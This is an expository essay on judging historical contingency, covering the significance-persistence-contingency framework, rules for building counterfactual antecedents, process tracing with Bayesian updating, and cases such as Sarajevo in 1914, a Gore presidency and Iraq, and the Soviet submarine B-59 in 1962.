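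*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) measures a delay against how long the result lasts, so a five-year delay counts for more with a short-lived fashion than with a long-lived constitution. The framework considers a feature of the world, such as a law or a technology, and an event that may have caused it. If *T* is the feature's duration given the event, and Δ*T* is the part of that duration that the event added, then contingency is Δ*T*/*T*. It is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event, and 0 if the event made no difference to how long it lasted. If a law was in force for fifty years and would otherwise have passed five years later, its contingency is 5/50, or 10%.

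This assumes that the law would have ended on the same date either way. If it had instead started five years later and still lasted fifty years, the formula would give 0 despite the delay, because the duration would be unchanged. MacAskill and colleagues say that their definitions make most intuitive sense when the event's main effect is to add time.

When the outcome is uncertain, they replace both durations with expected values. The four independent teams give an expected delay of 2.5 years, so an invention in use for fifty years would have a contingency of about 5%. Adding the one-in-four risk that the material is unobtainable raises the expected loss to 14.4 years (a quarter of fifty years plus three-quarters of 2.5 years) and contingency to 29%. A modest chance that something would never have happened can therefore raise contingency much more than a likely delay does.

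The other two parts of the framework are *persistence*, which is *T* itself, and *significance*, the average value of the added time. Multiplying all three gives the total value that the event added. In their example, a feature is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods, and without the event it would have been present only in the second and third. The event adds two of the four periods, worth 9 in total, so contingency is one half. They also sketch an alternative that defines contingency as the share of value added, here 9 out of 15, or 60%. This figure is higher because the added periods include the most valuable one.

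### When a short delay still matters

A low percentage can go with a large effect if a rival sets a different standard first. Suppose two firms are about to launch incompatible versions of a product, a month apart, and whichever is first will set the standard for fifty years. If the leading firm fails, the standard is set one month later, so the contingency of having one at all is about 0.2%. But the leading firm's own standard never takes hold, so its contingency is 100%. If the rival version is less safe or harder to repair, users will have the worse product for fifty years.

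Bell's lead of a few hours made almost no difference to the date of the telephone, but it still mattered if it decided who held the patent. Measuring each feature separately avoids confusing the two. MacAskill and colleagues allow for this by adding up the value of several features of the same event.

### Finite and unlimited periods

Since the chance that someone else would have succeeded grows with time, a claim of contingency also needs an end date. Hadari and Koberda (2026) make this point about mathematics in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*. They propose letting communities of AI systems develop mathematics independently to see which concepts recur. They call a concept contingent, relative to a set of starting points and a goal, if one community reaches the goal with it and another reaches the goal without it. They add that a concept can be contingent over a finite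 period without being contingent over arbitrarily long histories. For example, a community that lacks the concept after a century might develop it in the next.

They also distinguish two ways in which a concept can be necessary. Either every successful history develops it eventually, or every successful history develops it by some fixed date. For example, if the four teams work forever at a constant rate, one of them is certain to succeed eventually, but there is no date by which success is certain.

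People who call a technology inevitable often mean only that it would come eventually. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that a technological singularity, a transformation of human life by runaway technical progress, was bound to come. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) notes that he was surer of the result than of the process, which he thought unpredictable and unimportant. A prediction with no date and no particular form is very hard to refute, and it is little help in judging whether a decision mattered in the ten years after it was made.

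## Building an alternative that could have happened

After stating the outcome, a historian can turn to the antecedent, the "if" part of the counterfactual. Any decision has endless imaginable alternatives, but most don't help in judging whether its makers could have chosen differently. Political scientists have published several lists of rules for finding a useful alternative. They disagree about how much theory a counterfactual needs but largely agree on how to begin.

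### From the decision to the antecedent

The historian begins by naming one decision and its date. President Kennedy's choice of a naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 is narrow enough to have definite alternatives. American policy throughout the crisis is too broad, because it includes dozens of decisions.

The next step is to list the options that the people involved discussed. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, notes that American officials tried to estimate how the Soviet Union would respond to a blockade, an air strike or an invasion, so an air strike belongs on the list. Scholars disagree about which options to include. Ferguson would include only options that contemporaries recorded. Capoccia and Kelemen would include only available options that the actors considered and narrowly rejected. The historian Paul Schroeder would also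 examine options that contemporaries failed to see.

The political scientist Jack Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, suggests asking why decision-makers missed an option. If a message went astray in a system that normally worked, a small change would have brought the option to their attention. If they ignored the option because they lacked the money or feared the reaction at home, it would have taken a large change for them to consider it. Game theorists use a similar test. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone, so a choice that would have left the decision-maker worse off is a poor candidate for an alternative. If a game has several equilibria, each is a reasonable alternative to the others.

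The historian then looks for the smallest change that would have led someone to take the option. "Kennedy orders an air strike" names the alternative without explaining why he would have chosen it. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for restraint, so a historian might suppose that McNamara fell ill that week. That is a small change, but the historian would still need evidence that McNamara's arguments had influenced Kennedy.

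The result of a hypothetical change can depend on how the change comes about. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, Virmajoki (2020) asks what he would have eaten one morning if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. He would have eaten bread if his children had finished the oatmeal, but if he had not gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either.

Finally, the historian asks what else would have had to be different for the alternative to happen. Some historians have argued that timely public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death in the fourteenth century. To adopt them, towns would have needed to know that people could affect the spread of disease, and to have the authority to restrict travel and trade over merchants' objections. Lebow considers both conditions unrealistic for the period, so the alternative is implausible even though the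 measures might have worked.

### Why the change should be small

The rule of *minimal rewrite* is that an imagined alternative should change as little of the real past as possible. Max Weber argued that the more we alter people's values, goals and surroundings, the less we can predict what they would have done. Lebow applies the rule to Ronald Reagan's part in ending the Cold War. To remove the president, he would suppose that the bullet that hit Reagan in 1981 had lodged a few millimetres closer to a vital organ. Undoing Reagan's 1980 election victory would require several changes to American politics, some of which might have affected the Cold War by themselves.

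Deaths and close elections make good antecedents because they replace one person without changing the economy or the political system. Levy cites a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who compared successful and failed assassination attempts and argued that outside factors determine which succeed. They found that successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and institutional change, while failed ones did not. This is good evidence that replacing a leader can matter, but it doesn't show whether replacing Reagan would have mattered.

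A small change can still be implausible. The philosopher Blaise Pascal suggested that Roman history might have been different if Cleopatra's nose had made her less attractive to Mark Antony. Lebow calls this change arbitrary because nothing in the situation would have given her a different nose. He prefers several small, realistic changes to a single unrealistic one.

Levy adds that an antecedent is better the more probable it was beforehand and the less probable the real event was. A victory for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election is a strong antecedent by this standard, since it required only a few more valid ballots in Florida. Whether he would then have invaded Iraq in 2003 is a separate and harder question.

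The rule matters most for questions of contingency since, as Virmajoki notes, a far-fetched change can still reveal what an outcome depended on.

### Cotenability

A counterfactual also relies on assumptions that connect its antecedent (the imagined change) to its consequent (the supposed result). *Cotenability*, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is the requirement that these assumptions, which the historian holds fixed, be consistent with one another and with the antecedent.

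The standard example of a failure is Fogel's study of the American economy without railways. Fogel assumed that without trains, Americans would have developed the internal combustion engine and the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that anyone with the technology to build cars could also have built railways. Fogel's assumption about how the economy would have coped without railways therefore implied that it would have had them. Levy mentions the possible solution of supposing that laws or financial regulations blocked railways but not cars.

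Virmajoki thinks the requirement is too strict. Suppose a colony of bacteria doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If there had been 8,000 bacteria instead of 4,000, there would have been 16,000 an hour later. This is clearly true, even though the doubling rule makes 8,000 impossible at that point.

His example shows that the connecting assumptions don't have to explain how the antecedent came about, but it doesn't justify Fogel's assumption. The doubling rule leaves the extra bacteria in place, whereas a theory on which Americans invent the car early would bring back the railways. The assumptions a historian uses to trace the consequences of a change must not undo that change.

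The historian also has to say which effects of the real event stay in place. In asking about Finland without the Winter War (the Soviet attack of 1939), a historian could assume that Finland still allied itself with Germany later or that it did not. Both assumptions are legitimate, but they lead to different questions.

### Three sets of criteria

In their 1996 edited volume, *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals. Lebow published eight criteria in 2000 for what he called plausible-world counterfactuals, which are meant to be realistic. Levy reorganised and extended the earlier lists for use in case studies.

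| Criterion | Meaning | Tetlock and Belkin | Lebow | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | State the antecedent, the consequent and the links between them. | Yes | Yes | Yes, in moderate detail |
| Cotenability | Make the connecting assumptions fit each other and the antecedent. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimal rewrite | Change as few established facts as possible. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enabling changes | Check that whatever makes the antecedent possible does not undermine it. | – | Yes | Part of cotenability |
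| Theory | Use links that agree with well-established theories. | Yes | Only name the theories and assumptions used | Yes, but narrower generalisations will do |
| Statistics | Use links that agree with well-established statistical patterns. | Yes | – | Useful but not essential |
| Projectability | Use generalisations that also hold in other cases. | Yes | – | Part of theory |
| Conjunction | Multiply the probabilities of the steps, but do not take a low result as proof that real history was inevitable. | – | Yes | Part of clarity |
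| Interconnection | Look for other things that the antecedent would change. | – | Yes | Part of cotenability |
| Return to course | Ask whether later events would have restored the original result. | – | Yes | Yes |
| Historical accuracy | Start the imagined world from the real people and conditions of the time. | – | – | Yes |
| Closeness in time | Trust a claim less as the gap between cause and effect grows. | – | – | Yes |
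| Rival claims | Test the counterfactual against a competing one. | – | – | Yes |

The main disagreement is about theory. Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought could support its own favourite counterfactuals, so they wanted to require links that researchers had tested elsewhere. Lebow objected that such criteria were unrealistic and too restrictive because, in his view, the social sciences have few if any generally accepted theories, and international relations has none.

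He also argued that the most believable changes, such as illnesses, accidents and undelivered messages, lie outside any theory of politics. Theories of international relations usually concern large features such as a country's type of government or the balance of power. A researcher can't alter these without rewriting much of history, so the requirement to use theory conflicts with the requirement to keep the change small.

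This last argument is weaker than it looks, because Tetlock and Belkin's criteria apply to the links between antecedent and consequent and so do not prevent a historian from starting with an accident. No theory has to predict that McNamara would fall ill, but the historian still needs some generalisation about how presidents respond to divided advice. Lebow's stronger point is that there are few accepted theories. Levy largely concedes this and allows generalisations that hold only under certain conditions, as well as different theories for different links. Virmajoki would go further and set out several possible histories, one for each credible theory. If those histories differ on the consequent, the historian should report the difference instead of choosing one.

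### Fearon's limit on distance

The political scientist James Fearon helped start this discussion in 1991 with *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*. He argued that disputes about which cause mattered more become disputes about which counterfactual is more plausible. In his chapter for Tetlock and Belkin's book, he proposed considering only causes close in time and space to their effects.

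Fearon would judge a counterfactual only when we understand the mechanisms well and the range is too short for them to interact chaotically. He illustrated the reason with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules about their neighbours. Their behaviour is regular over a few steps but becomes irregular over many, and society is far more complicated.

Lebow objected that nearly every change has several consequences, and that we would need to understand a case almost completely to know that a cause had only a small, nearby effect. He quoted the political scientist Steven Weber, who thought the rule would encourage researchers to vary only the factors they already understood.

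Much depends on the purpose. Fearon's limit costs little when a historian asks whether a vote in January changed a law in February, but it would rule out most questions about the following half-century. Levy treats distance as a reason for lower confidence and does not exclude longer claims. (The reliability of long chains of consequences is a separate problem, since even a perfect antecedent can lead into one.)

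### Miracle changes

Fearon called an antecedent that breaks these limits a "miracle" counterfactual. It describes an implausible or even impossible change, and nobody has to explain how it came about. Lebow's deliberately absurd example is that if the Bosnians had been dolphins, NATO would not have allowed their slaughter in the 1990s. It is meant to make people ask whether NATO would have acted sooner for victims who attracted more Western sympathy.

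Miracle changes, which could not plausibly have happened, can also test a theory. John Mueller imagined a Cold War without nuclear weapons and argued that the superpowers would still have avoided war, because both were broadly satisfied with their position and remembered the Second World War. Removing nuclear weapons from the twentieth century would require changing decades of science and politics, although a smaller change might have altered when they appeared. Mueller's argument is therefore about what kept the peace, and cannot show that a world without nuclear weapons was ever likely.

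A researcher who imagines a miracle must still trace its consequences. Mueller kept the Cuban missile crisis in his imagined history, but Lebow points out that Khrushchev would have had little reason to send missiles without nuclear warheads, because such missiles could not have deterred an American invasion.

The same antecedent can suit one purpose and not another. Levy considers the claim that there would have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been a democracy. He argues that whatever made it democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that we could not attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy. He accepts that the scenario could still help explore what a theory implies.

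### Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo

The murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 shows the difference between a weak antecedent and a strong one. Suppose a historian wants to know whether the First World War depended on the murder, and begins with "If there had been no Slav nationalism in the Balkans, the archduke would have survived." He probably would have, but removing Slav nationalism would also alter decades of politics in Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and the two states might have had no quarrel in 1914. If the imagined world stays at peace, we can't tell whether the archduke's survival made any difference.

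The events of the day allow a much smaller change. One of the conspirators attacked the archduke's party on its way to the city hall and missed him. Later, the lead cars in the procession took a wrong turn, and his car stopped to let them back up. It stopped in front of another conspirator, Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke and his wife, Sophie, at close range. Lebow imagines that the procession either kept to its planned route or ended after the first attack. According to Levy, the plot had been more likely to fail than to succeed. The wrong turn was an accident, but ending the procession would have been a choice, so only the second change bears on whether somebody could have decided differently.

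"The archduke survives" is still too vague. Levy lists several ways it could have happened: Princip shoots and misses, he kills only Sophie, he never fires after the first attack, or nobody attacks at all. Austria-Hungary could have responded differently to each. Lebow's small change leaves the first attack in place, so Vienna would still have had an attempt on the heir's life to answer. The archduke also opposed the war party, by his grandson's account. A historian who found that his survival made war less likely would have to work out whether this was because Vienna had less of a grievance or because the archduke was there to argue against war.

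The consequent needs its own evidence, even when the antecedent is well supported. Lebow argues that without the assassination at Sarajevo there would almost certainly have been no world war. He thinks that by 1917 Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to abandon the Schlieffen Plan, its scheme for defeating France before Russia could fully mobilise, and adopt a more defensive strategy. Levy replies that German leaders would have foreseen this and had an even stronger motive to fight before it happened. Both accept the same antecedent but disagree about how German leaders would have acted. To resolve that disagreement, the historian needs evidence about German plans and fears rather than more detail about the archduke's route through Sarajevo.

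### How antecedents fail

A common mistake is to build the alternative on an option that nobody in power considered. Ferguson argued that a larger German army might have prevented the First World War, because a more secure Germany would have had less reason to fight. General Erich Ludendorff proposed adding 300,000 men in 1913, but Lebow objects that the chancellor never seriously considered the plan and that Ferguson himself called the extra spending "politically impossible". The alternative therefore breaks Ferguson's own rule of using only options that contemporaries considered. It also ignores how other countries would have reacted. If France and Russia had each expanded their armies by half as much, Germany would have been no more secure.

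A small change can bring larger ones with it. Richard Nixon narrowly lost the 1960 presidential election, so it is easy to imagine him in office during the missile crisis, and reasonable to think he would have ordered an air strike. But Lebow points out that Nixon might well have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed landing in Cuba in April 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to receive the missiles. Changing only the advice Kennedy heard avoids this problem, because everything before October 1962 stays the same.

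People also choose antecedents because of the conclusions they lead to. Tetlock and Belkin called the results "counterfactuals of convenience". After the missile crisis, former Kennedy officials and many scholars claimed that Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles if Kennedy had been firmer over the Bay of Pigs and Berlin. The claim supported a policy of firmness, and according to Lebow it helped shape later decisions, including the American intervention in Vietnam. There was no evidence for it, and evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev years suggested that Khrushchev had instead overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared he was preparing to invade Cuba.

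Levy's rule about rival claims is a useful safeguard here. The opposite claim was that a firmer Kennedy would have made Khrushchev more afraid for Cuba and more eager to defend it with missiles. To choose between the two claims, the officials needed evidence of what Khrushchev feared, which they did not have.

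## Reading the documents for how the choice was made

A historian has to work from the records people left behind to find out what Khrushchev feared in 1962, or whether the library chairwoman had already made up her mind. Political scientists call this *process tracing*, which means testing rival explanations of one case against evidence of the steps between cause and outcome. Collier (2011) stresses in *Understanding Process Tracing* that the evidence must be diagnostic, meaning that it helps a researcher judge between hypotheses.

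The two hypotheses to compare are that the decision was open and that it was already settled. If it was open, we would expect to find drafts for more than one outcome, late changes of mind, and requests for information that could have altered the decision. If it was settled, we would expect to find earlier commitments and preparations for only one outcome.

Collier advises starting with a timeline and describing each step carefully before explaining it. One of his examples is Nina Tannenwald's 1999 study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons after 1945. She argued that public horror at the bombings grew into a taboo that policymakers came to accept. If so, later presidents were less free to use the weapons than the size of their arsenal suggests. Before comparing the taboo with other reasons for restraint, she had to establish whether the horror was real, how widespread it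 was, and whether it amounted to a taboo.

### Evidence from before and after the outcome

People who write before a decision cannot adjust their account to fit what happened next. The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence by how much the outcome could have influenced the witness, from least to most.

| Evidence | Possible influence of the outcome | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, dated memos and papers on rejected options, from before the decision | None, if the date is genuine | The writer may have wanted to persuade a superior |
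| Diaries and private letters from the same days | Little, unless the writer revised them later | Writers flatter themselves and leave things out |
| Minutes and public explanations from just after the decision | The writer knew the decision but not its consequences | Officials often smooth over disagreements |
| Testimony under oath | The witness knows the consequences and may be blamed for them | Penalties deter lies but not honest mistakes |
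| Memoirs and later interviews | The witness has had years to fit the story to the result | There is no penalty for errors, and few people can check |

The ranking covers only one source of error. A minister testifying under oath may know far more than a clerk who kept a diary. A lawsuit can also bring out both kinds of evidence, as Musk v. OpenAI did with private messages and sworn testimony about OpenAI's founding.

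A paper on a rejected option proves that officials knew about the alternative, but not that anyone might have chosen it. Staff sometimes list two unacceptable options to make a third look reasonable. Costly preparation is better evidence that an option was open. If the library committee paid an architect to draw up plans for the railway yard, it had probably not ruled the yard out.

Later recollection is the weakest evidence, partly because people have reputations to protect. In 2006 Hillary Clinton said she would not have voted in 2002 to authorise force in Iraq if she had known what she had since learned. Levy cites her remark to show how politicians use counterfactuals to distance themselves from failed policies. It tells us little about how close she came to voting no. (Even honest witnesses remember past events as more predictable than they were, which is a separate problem.)

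### Van Evera's four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests by how much a researcher learns from finding a piece of evidence and from failing to find it. Collier illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head. The main suspect is Fitzroy Simpson, who had been hanging around the stables to get inside information about a race.

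| Test | If the evidence is there | If it is not | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The hypothesis becomes slightly more likely | It becomes slightly less likely | The dog did nothing when the horse disappeared, so it probably knew the visitor, who may have been Straker |
| Hoop | The hypothesis survives | It is ruled out | If Simpson was the killer, he needed a weapon. He had one, so he remained a suspect |
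| Smoking gun | The hypothesis is confirmed | It becomes somewhat less likely | Curry hid the taste of the opium that drugged the stable boy. Only Straker's household could have added the curry, so the plot began there |
| Doubly decisive | The hypothesis is confirmed and its rivals are ruled out | It is ruled out | Holmes rules out Simpson and suicide, and several weaker clues then show that the horse kicked Straker |

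Holmes needed a combination of clues for the last test because a single clue is rarely decisive in both directions, and this is also true in social science.

The category also depends on what the researcher assumes. Straker was carrying a surgical knife, which is a smoking gun for the hypothesis that he meant to injure the horse if no trainer would ever have such a knife, but only a straw in the wind if it was merely unusual. More generally, Mahoney says that hoop and smoking gun tests become straws in the wind when there is considerable doubt about them.

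In the library case, an undecided chairwoman would almost certainly have opened the surveyor's file on the yard. If a historian finds the file still sealed among her papers, the hypothesis that she was undecided fails a hoop test. A speech in her handwriting, dated that morning and announcing a vote for the yard, would be close to a smoking gun for the hypothesis. The absence of such a speech would be only weak evidence against it, since most undecided people don't write one.

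### How far one document should change the estimate

Evidence about a choice almost never makes a hypothesis certain or impossible. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, therefore treats the four tests as matters of degree and uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If *E* is a document, the rule is:

P(open | *E*) = P(open) × P(*E* | open) / [P(open) × P(*E* | open) + P(settled) × P(*E* | settled)]

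The historian needs three numbers: the probability, before seeing the document, that the choice was open; the chance of finding the document if the choice was open; and the chance of finding it if the choice was settled. Suppose the historian starts at 50%. Suppose also that an undecided chairwoman would have left a draft speech for the yard 30% of the time, and one bound by her promise would have done so 5% of the time, perhaps to hide her intentions. The draft is six times as likely if the choice was open, so even odds become six to one, and the probability rises to 6/7, or about 86%.

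This ratio of six is called the likelihood ratio. If the historian had started at 10%, the same draft would have raised the probability only to 40%. If a thorough search had found no draft, the probability would have fallen from 50% to about 42%. Similarly, in Bennett's own example of a smoking gun, the probability rises from 40% to 73% if the evidence is found but falls only to 36% if it is not.

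The political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs plotted the four tests on a diagram whose axes are the two chances of finding the evidence. The diagram shows why the ratio alone is not enough. A document with chances of 90% and 15% also has a ratio of six and raises even odds to 86%. But its absence would lower the probability to about 11%, because an open choice would nearly always have left such a document.

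In 2017, Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman published guidelines for making these calculations explicit. They ask researchers to imagine in turn that each rival hypothesis is true, and to judge how surprising the evidence would then be. This guards against the common mistake of forgetting that evidence can fit a hypothesis and still count against it. For example, an undecided chairwoman might well have asked what it would cost to build on the yard. But if a chairwoman who had promised the market was even more likely to ask, because she wanted objections to the yard, the request makes it less likely that she was undecided.

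Bennett concedes that the numbers in social science are often subjective guesses. Two historians who start out 30% and 70% confident in a hypothesis will end at 72% and 93% after reading a document with a likelihood ratio of six, so they will still disagree somewhat. A ratio of 28 would bring them closer, to about 92% and 98%.

### Would President Gore have invaded Iraq?

It is harder to work out what a different person would have done in the same office, because the archives record only what the actual office-holder did. Frank Harvey, a political scientist at Dalhousie University, tried to do this in *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011).

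Many people attribute the 2003 invasion of Iraq to George W. Bush and his neoconservative advisers, who had long wanted to remove Saddam Hussein. Stephen Walt, quoted on the blog Duck of Minerva, found it remarkable how few people it took to bring about the war. The journalist Thomas Friedman said he could name 25 people whose exile to a desert island a year and a half earlier would have prevented it. If they were right, there should have been no war had Al Gore, who nearly won the 2000 election, become president. In Dalhousie University's *Gore of War?* (2009), Harvey explained that he tested this by replacing Bush's administration, the theory's key variable, with Gore's.

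Harvey examined Gore's views, his likely advisers, Congress, the intelligence agencies, public opinion and Saddam's own behaviour. In April 2000 Gore had said that there could be no comprehensive peace while Saddam stayed in power. The Clinton administration, in which Gore was vice-president, had bombed Iraq in 1998. Senators Hillary Clinton and John Kerry voted to authorise force in October 2002, and Harvey saw no reason why they would have opposed the same policy under a Democratic president. Saddam had destroyed his banned weapons but stayed ambiguous about them because he wanted Iran and Israel to fear him. He also doubted that the Americans would fight a ground war, and Harvey argued that he would have misjudged Gore in the same way.

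In *President Al Gore and the 2003 Iraq War* (2012), Harvey concluded that Gore would very probably have gone to war too. UN weapons inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 any president would have wanted them back. Harvey thought the only way to get them back with strong powers was Bush's basic strategy of seeking authority from Congress and the UN and threatening force. He attributed the sequence of decisions to path dependence and momentum, since each step made it harder to turn back when Saddam did not fully cooperate.

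Lebow reviewed the book for ISSF, a forum on security studies. He praised its method and thought it refuted the claim that neoconservatives alone were responsible, because opposition to Saddam was much wider. But he doubted several of its steps, and Harvey (2012) answered him in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*.

Lebow warned against taking politicians' statements at face value. Harvey replied that he had never treated them as sufficient, and that almost no statements pointed the other way. This reply is weak because a candidate who would eventually invade and one who would settle for containment both had reason to say in 2000 that Saddam should go. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio of such a statement is close to one, so a long list of them adds little. There is also some contrary evidence. In a speech in San Francisco in September 2002, Gore warned that Bush's course on Iraq could seriously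 damage the fight against terrorism. Harvey takes Gore's position that year as support for working through the UN. That is a fair reading, but it leaves open what Gore would have done if the UN had refused to back an invasion.

The two also disagreed about public opinion. Lebow argued that Americans worried about Iraq because the Bush administration worked constantly to make them worry. Harvey answered that Democrats had described Iraq's weapons as a serious threat for years, and that support for Bush rose once he adopted the multilateral approach that Gore favoured. On Afghanistan, Lebow suggested that a different campaign there might have changed the context for Iraq. Harvey thought that a quicker success would have freed Gore to turn to Iraq, and that sending many more troops would have made little difference. If both a quick success and a larger commitment lead to Iraq, Harvey's argument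 depends on showing that Gore would have made Iraq a priority.

The political scientist Saunders (2013) asks what kind of war Gore would have considered. She judges presidents' beliefs from what they said before taking office, so that later crises cannot have shaped the evidence. During the 2000 campaign, Bush openly scorned nation-building, while Gore repeatedly stressed its importance. A president who expects to rebuild a country after invading it will expect the war to cost much more, and may decide against it.

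In a comment on Nexon (2013), *Tiwesdaeg the Left Hand of Linkage*, Saunders called an Iraq war under Gore "highly, highly unlikely". Democrats reacted to Iraq after Bush had put it on the agenda, and she found it hard to imagine Gore putting it there. This weakens the Senate vote as evidence, because Clinton and Kerry were responding to a request that Gore might never have made. She added that Gore could have persuaded other leaders to support continued inspections, and that voters might not have punished him for backing down if he explained why. Nexon also found Harvey's conclusion very difficult to sustain.

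Harvey's evidence is good for the early steps. Gore would probably have wanted the inspectors back, and Congress would probably have supported a threat of force. The evidence is much weaker for the final decision to invade, where Gore's beliefs about the cost of the war would have mattered most. If the path to war had five steps, each with an 85% chance given the ones before, the chance of war would be only 44%. Momentum could raise the chance of the later steps above 85%, but Harvey would need to show it was strong enough to overcome Gore's other options.

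A historian can repeat this test for another office by tracing the steps the real office-holder took and looking, at each step, for evidence from before the outcome of how the replacement would have acted. The answer does not by itself show how open the choice was. If Gore would have stayed out, the war depended on who won in 2000, but Bush may still have been as firmly committed as the chairwoman who had promised the market. If Gore would have invaded, the pressures on any president were strong, which is some evidence that Bush's choice was less open than it seemed.

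### Missing papers, interested witnesses and shared sources

Historians often have to decide what to conclude when they cannot find a document. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* repeats Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel's example that if you feel in your pocket for change and find none, you have strong evidence that there is none. Archives are seldom as easy to search as a pocket. Suppose only one in five of the chairwoman's papers survived, regardless of their content. Finding her draft speech would still raise a probability of 50% to 86%, but failing to find it would lower the probability only to 49%, compared with 42% if all her papers had survived. If someone had removed the embarrassing papers, failing to find the draft would be harder to interpret.

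Witnesses also misstate how free they were. Leaders who are proud of a result tend to exaggerate their freedom, and leaders who are blamed for one tend to claim that they had no choice. Early documents can be misleading too. Negotiators who want a concession may claim that their parliament has left them no room to compromise, and governments that want to frighten an opponent may claim to be considering every option. An admission that damages the speaker is more convincing, because the speaker had less reason to invent it. Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* lists "confessions" alongside smoking guns as typical evidence in process tracing.

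The researcher can introduce errors too. After reading the draft speech, a historian may put the chance that an undecided chairwoman would write one at 60%, when they would have said 30% before reading it. That would double the likelihood ratio. A historian may also revise a hypothesis when a document doesn't fit it. TASO advises that the larger the revision, the more important it is to test it on new evidence, since otherwise the researcher can explain away every anomaly.

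Fairfield and Charman have nevertheless defended moving back and forth between evidence and hypotheses, which is how most historians work. Banning this would be impractical, but historians can write down how likely the document would be under each hypothesis and ask a colleague who has not seen it to do the same. They can also check whether their conclusions match their evidence. Bennett calculates that anyone whose confidence in a hypothesis rises from 40% to 95% must think the evidence is about 28 times more likely under that hypothesis than under its rivals. A historian who finds that figure too high should be less confident in the conclusion.

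Finally, documents that share a source can look like independent confirmation. Two independent documents with a ratio of six each would raise even odds to 36 to one, or about 97%. But if a councillor's diary repeats what he read in the chairwoman's draft, it adds nothing to the draft's 86%. Lebow raised this problem about Iraq, because foreign intelligence agencies had based their estimates partly on American information. Harvey agreed, but replied that the same would have been true under Gore. The shared source made the agencies' agreement poor evidence that Iraq had the weapons, but Gore might have found that agreement as convincing as Bush did.

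## What near misses do and do not show

A near miss is an event that suggests history almost went differently, such as a measure that passed by a few votes, an averted accident, or a reform that failed despite wide support. To use one as evidence of contingency, a historian has to identify a small change that would have produced the other outcome and show that it could realistically have happened.

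A narrow margin does not by itself show that a choice was contingent. Suppose a parliament of 100 members passes a law by 51 votes to 49. If every member was certain to follow party orders, the result was as fixed as the vote of the chairwoman bound by her promise. But suppose 46 members were certain to vote for the law, 44 were certain to vote against it, and the other ten each decided as if by tossing a coin. The law needed five of those ten votes and had about a 62% chance of getting them. The count is the same in both cases, so the historian needs evidence that some members wavered. A wide margin can also make a contingent result look fixed, if members joined the winning side once they saw that it would win.

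### The submarine B-59 in October 1962

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left their Arctic base for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. When the missile crisis began, the US Navy hunted them without knowing about the torpedoes. On 27 October its ships and aircraft found one of them, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to signal that it should surface. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, the temperature inside had reached 45–50°C, and men were fainting.

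Vadim Orlov, who led a radio interception team on board, described what followed in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, from the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and thought war might already have started. After an unusually strong explosion, he ordered an officer to get the nuclear torpedo ready. He then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and the political officer, and decided to surface instead.

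Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the crisis after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, reported by the National Security Archive (2022), Savitsky climbed the conning tower at night, saw searchlights and low-flying aircraft, and believed he was under attack. He called for an urgent dive and told his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling, called him back and calmed him down. Nobody passed the order to the torpedo officer.

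In both versions, Arkhipov spoke to the captain before anyone fired. In Ketov's, the blocked stairway also gave him time to speak. It is less clear whether the rules would have stopped Savitsky. The National Interest's *How 1 Russian Submarine During the Cuban Missile Crisis* repeats the popular story that a launch required the officers' unanimous approval and that Arkhipov refused his. Orlov mentions a consultation but no such rule. In *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, Drent (2003) cites a Russian book based on interviews with veterans, according to which only the minister of defence could authorise the nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) describes oral instructions to use the torpedoes if an American attack pierced the hull. A captain who needed the minister's permission was less likely to fire, but he might have ignored the rule if he believed that war had begun.

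The sources also disagree about whether Savitsky knew what the explosions meant. Drent writes that Savitsky had received the American surfacing procedure by radio, but the submarine commanders told interviewers that they never received it. If Savitsky did know, he had less reason to mistake the explosions for an attack.

All this testimony came decades later. Orlov was not on the conning tower, and Ketov was not on the submarine. Arkhipov was there, but in his 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he did not mention an order to prepare a nuclear weapon or his own part. He said that the captain could have ordered an emergency dive as soon as an aircraft opened fire, and that once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had fired at it or past it. The searchlights had briefly blinded the captain, and when he could see again,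 it was clear that the shots were passing alongside.

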